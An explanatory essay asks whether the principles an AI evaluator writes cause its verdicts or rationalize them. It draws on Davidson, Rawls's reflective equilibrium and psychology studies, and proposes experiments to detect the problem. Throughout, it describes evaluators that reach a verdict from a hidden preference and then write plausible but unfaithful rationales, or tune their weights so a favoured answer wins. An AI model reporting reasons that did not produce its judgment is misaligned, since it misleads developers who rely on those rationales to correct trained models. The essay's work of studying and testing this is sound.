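# Are the principles an AI writes while judging its reasons or its rationalizations?

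## When a written principle counts as the reason for a verdict

An AI evaluator, often called an LLM judge in the literature, is an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes a question and one or more answers and returns a verdict. The verdict may be a number, a ranking or a choice between two answers. A simple program can mark answers when there is an answer key. Evaluators are used when there isn't one, such as for judging whether a summary is good, whether advice to a grieving man is kind, or whether an act was wrong.

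Before scoring, many evaluators write principles, which are general claims about what makes an answer or an act better or worse. They turn these into criteria specific enough to score one answer against, and then apply the criteria. All of this text is the evaluator's rationale. It may be the reason for the verdict, as readers will naturally assume, or it may be a rationalization, meaning a rationale made to fit a verdict the evaluator reached on other grounds.

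### Why evaluators write principles

*TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical set of instructions for an evaluator. The evaluator must compare two answers impartially, considering their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must give a short explanation before its verdict, which is a letter that stands for A, B or a tie.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single score reduces several qualities to one coarse signal and gives developers little idea why an answer did badly. A rubric, a list of criteria that sometimes have weights, splits the judgment into parts that a person or a second evaluator can check one at a time. No fixed rubric suits every question, so some evaluators write new principles for each question, including DeepSeek-GRM, the system presented in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist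 Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Developers use the verdicts to rank models, largely because human grading is too slow and expensive at the scale they need. They also use the scores as rewards in training, which pushes the new model towards whatever scores well. An evaluator that writes a rationale and then gives such a score is called a generative reward model.

Whether a written principle produced the evaluator's scores matters when developers try to correct a trained model. Suppose the model is cruelly blunt, and its developers find "honesty outweighs kindness" throughout the evaluator's rationales. Rewriting that principle and training again can fix the problem only if the principle produced the scores. Otherwise, the rationales will change but the next model will be just as blunt.

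### Three questions about one principle

A written principle might support the verdict, might have produced it, and might also determine the verdict in the next case. If one of these is true, that is weak evidence for the other two.

Whether a principle supports a verdict depends only on the content of the two, so anyone can check it without knowing how the evaluator works. Support in this sense matches what philosophers of action call a normative reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action and help to justify it, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts. Its example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The obesity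 argument would still be just as good, and every argument in her speech for the tax could be sound.

The classic treatment of whether a reason produced an action is Donald Davidson's. "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in Davidson 2001) argues that reasons explain actions by causing them. On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair the primary reason and holds that it causes the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so.

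Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that giving a reason redescribes an action so that it fits a familiar pattern. When a driver raises his arm near a turning, we can make sense of the movement by saying that he was signalling. Davidson replies that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The driver might have had a reason to signal but raised his arm to wave at his sister. Signalling would still fit the familiar pattern, but it wouldn't be why he raised his arm. Similarly, an apt principle written beside an evaluator's verdict can fit the verdict without being the reason the evaluator reached it.

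Davidson calls every explanation by reasons a "rationalization", without implying bad faith. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a study of evaluators, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the word critically, for explanations that persuade people but cite features that did not cause the decision. The second sense is the relevant one for evaluators.

Causation alone is not quite enough either. Speaks (2004), in lecture notes on Davidson's paper, quotes a case from a later Davidson essay. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the loosening, but he did not loosen his grip for that reason, or intentionally at all. Causes have to work "in the right way", and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of what the right way is. Similarly, a principle an evaluator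 writes might shift its verdict because the principle is long or contains the word "harm", and not because of its content. A good test therefore checks that the verdict moves in the direction the principle's content implies.

Epistemologists ask the same question about beliefs. They call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye gives the example of Anna and Barry, who both have strong evidence that they will get an A in their course. Both believe they will, Anna because of the evidence and Barry because he hopes it is true, so only Anna's belief is based on the evidence.

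Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the one on which a belief is based. On causal accounts, the reason must cause or sustain the belief. On doxastic accounts, it is enough that the person thinks the reason is a good one. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also lists a dispositional account, on which the person would revise or drop the belief if they lost the reason.

The accounts disagree about a much-discussed example from Keith Lehrer, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. A superstitious lawyer believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is correct. But without his faith in the cards, the argument could never overcome his strong wish to see the killer found. Lehrer thinks the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge.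 Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, since the lawyer holds the belief only because of the cards.

The causal and dispositional accounts are the useful ones for evaluators, whoever is right about knowledge. If the cards had come out the other way, the lawyer would have thought his client guilty despite having the correct argument. Someone who relies on an evaluator needs to know about that kind of failure, and an evaluator's endorsement of its own principle does not protect against it.

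The literature on basing also shows that a belief can lose its first basis and come to rest on another, so whether a principle is the reason for a verdict is a separate question for each case. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man believes that Pablo Neruda was a great poet because of a bad inference, then gives up the inference but keeps the belief because Neruda won the Nobel Prize. Likewise, a principle that an evaluator wrote only to justify one verdict may determine the next if it stays in the rubric. A principle may also determine one verdict and have no effect on the next, because the evaluator writes a new set for every question.

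Research on language models partly captures this distinction with the terms "faithful" and "plausible". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper's worrying example is a courtroom judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Plausibility is not quite the same as support, since a bad argument may convince. But even a valid argument may be unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a model's written reasoning can set out a correct path to an answer without being the path the model took. Nobody can simply look inside a model and compare its explanation with its actual process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*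 (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness, which are based on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next.

### Four causal structures

A principle and a verdict can appear together for at least four reasons. In the table, a "hidden preference" is any unstated tendency to favour some answers over others, such as longer or more confident ones, whether or not the evaluator wants anything.

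| Structure | How the verdict comes about | What happens if someone else replaces the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The principle leads to the verdict | The verdict can change |
| Common cause | A hidden preference leads to the principle and, separately, to the verdict | The verdict stays |
| Verdict first | The evaluator settles on a verdict and then finds a principle to fit it | The verdict stays |
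| Selection | A hidden preference picks the principle, which then leads to the verdict | The verdict can change |

To test whether an evaluator reaches its verdict first and then fits principles to it, or whether a common cause produces both, an experimenter can give it the opposite verdict and ask for a rationale. If the evaluator fits principles to verdicts, it will write different principles. If a common cause produces both, it should write the same ones as before. Replacing the principle instead of the verdict does not distinguish the two explanations.

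Experiments on mathematics and logic show that at least the first two patterns occur. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered either a model's written reasoning or its instructions, held the other fixed, and measured the change in accuracy. When GPT-3.5, now an old model, solved school word problems, corrupting the numbers in its reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2 percent to 1.8 percent, while adding a wrong answer to the instructions as a hint had no effect. When it added long numbers, corrupting the reasoning barely changed accuracy (78.2 percent against 76.4), but the hint lowered it to 22.8 percent, so the written steps were not producing the answer. Bao and colleagues describe the model in such cases as explaining an answer it already leans towards.

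*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models. Only the written reasoning affected the answer in 30 percent of the model-and-task pairs for ordinary language models and in 63 percent for models with a separate thinking stage. Both papers also identify cases in which instructions and reasoning both affect the answer, or neither does, and Fu and colleagues think models usually mix reasoning with explaining. These tasks have correct answers, so a fall in accuracy reveals the influence. For moral and open-ended questions, an experimenter has to check whether the verdict itself changes.

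Making an evaluator write its principles before its verdict does not settle whether they are its reasons, because the model has the question and both answers before it writes anything. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give for DeepSeek-GRM, the principles depend on the question and on all the answers under review. The model can therefore lean towards one answer before it writes the first principle, and the principles can follow from that preference.

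An AI that writes its verdict before its principle isn't necessarily rationalizing either. The words written afterwards cannot have caused the verdict, but the standard they describe may have. A referee, for example, cites the rule after blowing the whistle, but the rule may well be why he blew it.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a user asks whether to tell a friend a painful truth. Answer A recommends telling her plainly, and answer B recommends sparing her. An evaluator scores both out of ten.

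| | Honesty | Kindness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Answer B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The evaluator states that honesty matters most and gives the three criteria weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total for an answer is the sum of each score times its weight, a rule that Tapwal and colleagues also use in their study:

A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.3

B: 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.0

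A wins, and the principle supports the verdict. An experimenter then changes the weights to 0.1 for honesty, 0.7 for kindness and 0.2 for autonomy, but keeps the same scores. A's weighted total falls to 5.3 and B's rises to 7.4. If the evaluator applies its stated weights, this change should reverse its verdict.

The experimenter has to hold the scores fixed, because an evaluator could otherwise accept the new weights and change A's scores so that A still wins. For example, under the kindness-heavy weights, raising A's kindness score from 4 to 8 brings its overall score to 8.1, which is enough to win.

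Verdicts vary from run to run, so the natural measure is a difference in probability. Call the honesty-heavy principles P and the kindness-heavy ones Q. Then

effect = Pr(evaluator chooses A, given P) − Pr(evaluator chooses A, given Q)

where the experimenter, not the evaluator, decides which set is in force. Suppose the evaluator chooses A in 90 of 100 runs under P and in 85 of 100 under Q. The effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. With samples of this size the standard error is also about 0.05, so the true effect could easily be zero. The evaluator likes A, and the principles have little or nothing to do with it. If the figures are 90 and 20, the effect is 0.70, far beyond chance, and the principles are plainly moving the verdict.

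The size of the swap also matters. With autonomy held at 0.2, A wins whenever honesty weighs more than about 0.29, so an evaluator should still prefer A after its honesty weight drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

An effect of 0.70 counts against common cause and verdict first, but it does not distinguish production from selection, because the experimenter supplied the principles and so removed the step at which a hidden preference would have picked them. An evaluator that prefers blunt answers and chooses its own principles can state any honesty weight from 0.3 upwards, apply it with correct arithmetic, and get A every time. Few readers would object to a weight of 0.35 or think 0.25 much wiser. The corrupt Chancellor could likewise adopt the rule that taxes should fall on whatever harms children, apply it strictly, and arrive at the tax her husband needs.

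*CASE* (2026) describes a method that blocks the direct route from a model's instructions to its answer, so that the instructions can affect the answer only through the written reasoning. This does not remove the difficulty, because any influence already in the reasoning still reaches the answer. Tapwal and colleagues make a similar point about evaluators that work through set criteria before choosing, and warn that the rubric can amplify a rationalization.

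So under selection, the principle produced the verdict in the sense that a different principle would have given a different verdict, but not in the sense that the verdict could have gone the other way, because the evaluator would not have written a principle that favoured B. It therefore makes sense to measure both how much the principles affect the verdict and how much something irrelevant affects the choice of principles.

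Another case can help show whether an evaluator is choosing its weights to make the blunt answer win. Suppose the blunt answer now exaggerates the bad news and scores 4 on honesty, 3 on kindness and 9 on autonomy, while a gentle, accurate answer scores 8, 7 and 4. Under the old weights, the gentle answer wins by 6.9 to 4.7. If the evaluator changes the weights to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the blunt answer wins by 7.9 to 4.7. A single change might reflect a real difference between the cases. But if the weights keep changing and the blunt answer keeps winning, the better explanation is that the evaluator is choosing weights to produce that result.

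## Reflective equilibrium: adjusting principles and judgments to each other

An evaluator that keeps changing its weights so that the blunt answer wins is fitting its principles to its verdicts. Moral philosophers openly do something similar. They start with judgments about particular cases and look for principles that match, and when the two conflict, they revise one or the other. If the principles and judgments come to agree, the philosopher has reached what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this method as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

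If reflective equilibrium is a sound method, a principle can come after a verdict and still justify it. But philosophers who use the method are supposed to give up some of their verdicts.

### From rules of inference to moral principles

In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) credit Nelson Goodman with proposing reflective equilibrium as an answer to what justifies our rules of inference. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), quoted in the reference entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*, Goodman says that we justify inferences by showing that they follow valid rules, and justify rules by showing that they fit valid inferences. He calls this circle "a virtuous one" because we can revise either, amending a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept and rejecting an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

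In ordinary inductive reasoning, we sometimes amend a rule and sometimes reject an inference that conflicts with one. The rule that whatever has happened every day so far will go on happening implies that a man who has woken up every morning of his life will never die, so we amend the rule. A gambler who has seen ten reds in a row feels sure that black is due, but we reject his inference and keep the rule that past spins don't affect the next one.

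Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, took a similar approach to moral principles. He begins with what he calls competent judges, people who are reasonably intelligent, well informed, open-minded and able to imagine other people's interests as their own. He then keeps only their considered judgments. A judgment counts as considered only if the judge does not stand to gain from it, has looked into the facts and feels certain, and if competent judges generally agree about similar cases. The judge must also not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because such a judgment would be bound to agree with the principle and so would be no evidence for it.

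Under this last condition of Rawls's, only verdicts that an evaluator gives without using its principles can show that those principles are good. Verdicts from an evaluator that writes its principles first and then follows them cannot show this, though the procedure may seem reassuring.

Rawls next looks for an "explication" of the considered judgments, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same verdicts, case by case. The principles only have to be a possible cause of the judgments, whose actual cause may have been emotion or upbringing. Rawls is therefore asking whether principles support verdicts, and he deliberately leaves aside whether they produced them.

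Support of this kind would mean little if people could write a separate principle for every case, and Rawls says that nothing is gained by doing so. He also sets four tests for a principle. It should fit the considered judgments of many people about many cases. Competent judges who discuss it freely should come to accept it, and it should settle disputed and new cases in a way they can accept. People should also sometimes give up a judgment because it conflicts with the principle. For example, people often blame a man for a trait he would have had whatever he chose, but many withdraw the blame when someone reminds them of the rule against blaming people for such traits.

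*Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* argues that Rawls then shifted his emphasis from foundations to coherence. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), our firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, are "provisional fixed points". We expect any theory of justice to agree with them, but we may still revise them. We are less sure how society should distribute wealth, so we look to principles for guidance there.

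Rawls also imagines people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position, so that nobody can tailor a principle to his own case. A man who knows he is rich may propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, but he would probably propose the opposite if he knew he was poor.

### An example of revision in both directions

In a hypothetical case, Nora has firm opinions about three lies. A doctor told a patient his scan was clear when it showed cancer, to avoid frightening him. Nora thinks this was wrong. Her father, who has dementia, asks every morning where his wife is. She died years ago, but Nora tells him she is out shopping. Nora thinks this is fine. Her daughter, who is about to quit her job to write full time, asked what Nora thought of her novel. Nora thought it was bad but called it wonderful, and she thinks this was fine too.

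Nora first tries the principle that one should never deceive anyone. It fits the doctor's case but would make what she tells her father wrong. When she has told him the truth, he has grieved as if for the first time and forgotten by lunch. She is surer of her judgment about him than of the principle, so she changes the principle to "do not deceive people about what they need to know to make their own decisions". This fits both cases, because the patient had decisions to make about treatment, while her father has none that the truth would help with.

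However, her daughter did have a decision to make, so the lie about the novel is wrong under the new principle. Nora realises she had thought that lie was fine mainly because she wanted to avoid a miserable evening. She had something to gain from the judgment, so she should never have trusted it. This time she keeps the principle and gives up the judgment.

A few months later, her brother asks what she thinks of his plan to mortgage his house and open a restaurant. She thinks it is a terrible plan but would like to be encouraging. The principle requires her to tell him so. If she wants to make an exception because he is touchy, she has to find a relevant difference between him and her daughter, or reconsider what she decided about her daughter.

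Nora formulated the principle after making all three judgments, but it still gives her a good reason to condemn the doctor. It is more than a summary of her opinions, since she has already given up one of them because of it.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls distinguishes two versions of the method, which philosophers now call narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person considers only principles that roughly match what they already think, and corrects minor discrepancies. In the wide version, they consider every plausible alternative and the arguments for it, and may change their mind radically. Rawls thinks moral philosophy should aim for the wide version, though he doubts that anyone can fully reach it.

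Norman Daniels developed the wide version in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979). In his account, considered judgments and principles have to fit with each other and with background theories, such as theories of what a person is or how societies work. Nora, for instance, would have to consider the rival principle that deception is fine whenever it does more good than harm. She would also have to consider what psychologists know about dementia. If she learned that people often stay suspicious long after forgetting a lie, she would have reason to reconsider what she tells her father.

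Daniels adds what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an independence constraint. The background theories must support the principles on grounds that are partly independent of the judgments the principles already fit. If Nora defends her principle with a theory that autonomy matters more than comfort, but believes the theory only because she thinks the doctor acted wrongly, she is counting the doctor's case twice. An evaluator can do the same if it backs a principle with a more general one and has written both to suit one verdict. The second principle then lengthens the rationale without adding support for the verdict.

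### A formal model

Descriptions of the method tend to be vague about when a judgment should give way. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model of narrow equilibrium that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and the theory's content is everything that follows from them. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, score the commitments and theory together:

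account = 1 − (D / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

faithfulness = 1 − (L / N)²

N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations. D adds up the mismatches between commitments and theory. It rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the agent has no view. L is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or now denies. The overall score is a weighted sum:

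Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

where the weights a, s and f add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10.

In the model, "faithfulness" measures how many of her initial commitments an agent has kept. Research on language models uses the word differently, to mean that a rationale reports what produced a verdict. Someone who never changes a verdict and invents principles to defend each one gets a perfect faithfulness score in the model.

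The agent first picks the theory that gives the highest Z for her current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z for that theory. She repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Z never falls, and the process always stops. Of 500 runs with random initial commitments, 95 percent ended at the highest possible Z.

One of the paper's examples has seven sentences. The first, s1, implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, while s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4. The agent starts out accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5, which is inconsistent because s2 rules out s4. The best theory has s1 as its only principle. It implies s3, s4 and s5 but contradicts s2. The formulas show what happens if she accepts the rest of the theory's content and then either keeps or rejects s2.

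| | Keeps s2 | Rejects s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Account | 0.980 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0.980 |
| Z | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The agent rejects s2 because account has more weight than faithfulness. Either choice lowers her score on one of the two measures by (1/7)², or about 0.02. If the weights were swapped, she would keep s2 despite holding the same theory. Critics say reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. They do not say which weights are right, so the disagreement is more precise in their model but still unresolved.

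In another example, the agent starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. A theory based on s1 and a theory based on s2 then do equally well, and the model chooses between them at random. An evaluator with a hidden preference could break every such tie the same way, and its principles would still be in perfect equilibrium with its verdicts.

### How to tell whether a principle does any work

A principle written after a verdict can justify that verdict if the principle can also overturn other judgments and constrain later ones. An experimenter can check both conditions from the evaluator's behaviour alone.

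To test whether an evaluator adjusts its principles and verdicts to each other, an experimenter first records its verdicts on a set of cases without asking for principles. The evaluator then states its principles, and the experimenter picks, say, 50 cases where they conflict with its verdicts. The evaluator judges these cases again with the principles in view. If it changes no verdicts and finds an exception every time, it is fitting its principles to its verdicts. If it changes all 50, it may simply be obeying whatever text is in front of it, and would obey a bad principle as readily. An evaluator that is seeking equilibrium should change some verdicts and amend some principles, and should give up its least stable verdicts first. The experiment also needs a control group of cases that the evaluator judges again with an irrelevant principle in view, since verdicts can change simply because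 a case is judged twice.

An experimenter can test whether a principle constrains later verdicts by showing it, without the original verdict, to a second judge, who then predicts the evaluator's verdicts on new cases. This test follows from *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, which requires that any competent person who applies the principles should get the same results. If the predictions are no better than they would be without the principle, the principle does not constrain the verdicts. If the evaluator explains a failed prediction by adding an exception, it should apply that exception to its earlier cases too.

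Passing both tests would show that Nora now holds a principle that would lead her to condemn the doctor whatever she feels about doctors. But she might have condemned him at first because she dislikes doctors, so passing would not show that the principle produced her original verdict.

### Is equilibrium enough?

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility. Beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that the process justifies the beliefs. Someone in wide equilibrium has compared their judgments with rival principles, counterarguments and a great deal of other knowledge. This surely makes their view more credible than an untested opinion, but it only partly answers Brandt, because they use more of their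 own judgments to decide which arguments are convincing.

Peter Singer (2005) gives a reason to distrust some moral judgments. People tend to think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain imaging showed more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer attributes this to our ancestors having evolved amid violence at close quarters, not switches and railway tracks. He sees no moral significance in that difference, and concludes that such judgments should not have the central role that reflective equilibrium gives them.

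Defenders such as Folke Tersman can accept all this. They treat Singer's explanation as a background theory, then discard or revise the judgments it discredits. They can respond in the same way to evidence that the order of cases affects philosophers' judgments. Singer complains that a method this accommodating is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the description but rejects the criticism. He says the method still forbids declaring any class of judgments justified in advance or excluding one from the start. Even so, an outsider learns very little from hearing that someone has reached equilibrium, and would learn much more from a list of the judgments that person gave up and why.

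Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) ask whether equilibrium is enough even when a person has followed the method perfectly. Someone might judge, calmly and confidently, that killing at random is morally required. Unless the method excludes unreasonable judgments at the outset, this one is an acceptable starting point, and the person may build a coherent morality around it. Carl Knight compares such a person to a scientist who believes unshakeably in creationism and can follow scientific procedure yet still reach unreasonable findings. This is a fair defence of the method, but in making it Knight concedes that equilibrium does not guarantee reasonable conclusions. Baumberger and Brun, who are sympathetic to the method, also argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that it requires more than a coherent position.

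An evaluator could have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it prefers long answers, states the principle "more detail is better", and corrects itself whenever it accidentally favours a short one. It passes both tests, and its principle does govern its verdicts, but many of those verdicts are bad.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. Singer and R. M. Hare accused Rawls of making morality subjective, and Singer also accused him of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replied that Rawls relies only on judgments that competent judges agree on. But agreement may be hard to find. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every agent was certain to reach an equilibrium, and found that the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. So two evaluators could both pass the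 tests and still disagree about which answer is better.

### Equilibrium in language models

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that developers who train models to behave well already use something like Daniels's method. He compares raw training text to unfiltered moral opinion, and human ratings of answers to considered judgments. His main criticism is of Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its answers under a written list of principles, the constitution. He says difficult cases should be able to change the constitution, but in practice it may stay fixed. He proposes scoring how well a model's judgments fit its principles, so that persistent conflict would prompt people to review the constitution.

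The comparison is loose because Brophy lists the constitution both among the principles and among the background theories. Daniels's constraint requires a background theory to have some support of its own, but Brophy says that for the model the constitution is just a set of instructions from the designers. He also says that the designers, not the model, do the real reflecting. His argument therefore concerns whether a company can justify the principles it trains on, and does not establish whether an evaluator's own principles can change its verdicts. His dismissal of models' explanations as "post hoc confabulations" is too sweeping, because in experiments by Bao and colleagues, corrupting a model's written reasoning sometimes ruined its answers.

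Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, come closer to having a model do the adjusting. They study how models can become more accurate without outside feedback. Their algorithm gives a model many questions, picks one, and samples a new answer based on the model's current answers to all the others. It then repeats this with other questions, and the answers gradually come to fit together. They explicitly connect this process with reflective equilibrium.

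They also prove that the approach succeeds when the model's starting tendencies closely approximate whatever generates the correct answers. This is a conditional reply to Brandt, since it shows that coherence improves judgments if they were fairly reliable to begin with. Brandt would still ask whether a model's moral judgments are fairly reliable. The algorithm adjusts answers to fit other answers and does not need to write principles, so it can improve verdicts without giving reasons for them.

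There is better evidence that written principles can constrain what a model does. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way of training models to reason about whatever principles a user supplies. Across five models, using principles that were not in the training, the method won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons against only putting the principles in the model's instructions. It won 66.8 to 86.9 percent against instructions that explicitly told the model to reflect on the principles. But following new principles is only half of Goodman's circle, which also requires amending a principle that gives an unacceptable result.

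To adjust its principles and judgments to each other, a model has to notice when they conflict. *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* argues that language models can't robustly detect conflicts between norms and resolve them rationally, and that newer reasoning models have not fixed this. If that is right, an evaluator may follow each principle well enough and still miss the cases that should make it revise one.

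### Principles that an evaluator throws away

An evaluator that writes new principles for every question, as DeepSeek-GRM does, and then discards them can still do part of what Nora did. It can initially favour one answer, write a principle that supports the other, and change its verdict. But a discarded principle cannot constrain later verdicts. If Nora forgot her principle after each conversation, she could be frank with her daughter and flatter her brother without noticing any inconsistency.

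This is easy to miss when looking at one question at a time. In the formal model, a theory with one principle always gets a systematicity score of 1, however little follows from it, so the evaluator seems perfectly systematic on each question. But if its principles for 100 questions are all different and imply nothing beyond themselves, the score for the whole set is 1 − (99/100)², or about 0.02.

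One defence of these evaluators is that different questions need different criteria. Rhyme matters in a sonnet but not in tax advice. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls treats everyday rules as maxims, which record the results of applying deeper principles to common kinds of case. The evaluators' criteria could likewise vary while the deeper principles stayed the same. But someone would have to be able to state those principles, and the principles would have to explain why honesty has a weight of 0.5 when one friend asks for advice and 0.1 when another does.

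The evaluator might still write much the same principles each time without remembering them, as a person with amnesia might still have consistent standards. An experimenter could collect the principles from 100 questions, merge the duplicates, and give the resulting list to a second judge. If the list is short and lets the second judge predict the evaluator's verdicts on new questions, the evaluator has in effect kept its principles. It hasn't if the list is almost as long as the set of questions or doesn't help the second judge predict the verdicts.

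An evaluator that reads both answers before writing its principles could also tailor them to the answer it prefers. Like Rawls's rich man, it can tell which answer each principle would favour. Developers could give it a partial veil of ignorance by having it write the principles from the question alone. They could also save its principles and require it to apply or amend them in later cases. Any amendment would have to cover the questions it had already judged.

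## Experiments on whether stated principles drive people's moral verdicts

People also give reasons for their verdicts, and psychologists have been testing since the 1970s whether those reasons are the real ones. Usually, the experimenter changes one thing to see whether it affects people's answers, then asks them why they answered as they did.

### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

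In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", which was expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though they could still remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson admit that a student who cited his mother's detergent may have been right about one cause, perhaps a bigger one than the word pair.

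People also cite factors that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86 percent of those who had read the description said it increased the impact. Students who had not read the description predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported.

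Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, not by observing their own thinking. Such an explanation is accurate only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. If they are right, people explain their own choices little better than well-informed strangers could. The comparison with students who hadn't read the passage would also work for AI evaluators. If a second model sees only the two answers and the verdict but writes the same rationale as the evaluator, the rationale is no evidence that the evaluator can report how it reached the verdict.

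The studies do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's paper was hugely cited but that no experimental programme had continued its work. They tried to fill that gap with research on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made.

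### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) makes a similar claim about moral verdicts. It opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again, and feel closer as a result. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the two will be hurt, although nobody is hurt in the story. Many eventually say they can't explain it but just know it is wrong.

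Haidt explains this with the social intuitionist model. He defines a moral intuition as a verdict that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of steps leading up to it. In his model, intuitions cause verdicts, and reasoning usually begins afterwards, when someone has to justify the verdict to others. He compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case. Of the four causal structures that can link a principle to a verdict, this is the one in which the verdict comes first.

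In Haidt's model, reasoning still has some influence. One person's arguments can change another's verdict, though Haidt thinks they usually do so by triggering new intuitions rather than by logic. People can also reason their way to a verdict in private, or imagine themselves in someone else's position, which gives them a second, conflicting intuition. Haidt expects both to be uncommon. He offers the model only as a plausible alternative to theories in which reasoning causes verdicts.

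Some of Haidt's evidence is correlational. He found that people's emotional reactions to harmless taboo violations predict their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm do, but people may be upset by an act because they think it is wrong. Haidt fairly raises the same objection to the work of Turiel and colleagues, who found in 1991 that people who believed life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that such beliefs shape moral verdicts. He replies that the verdict may just as well have produced the belief.

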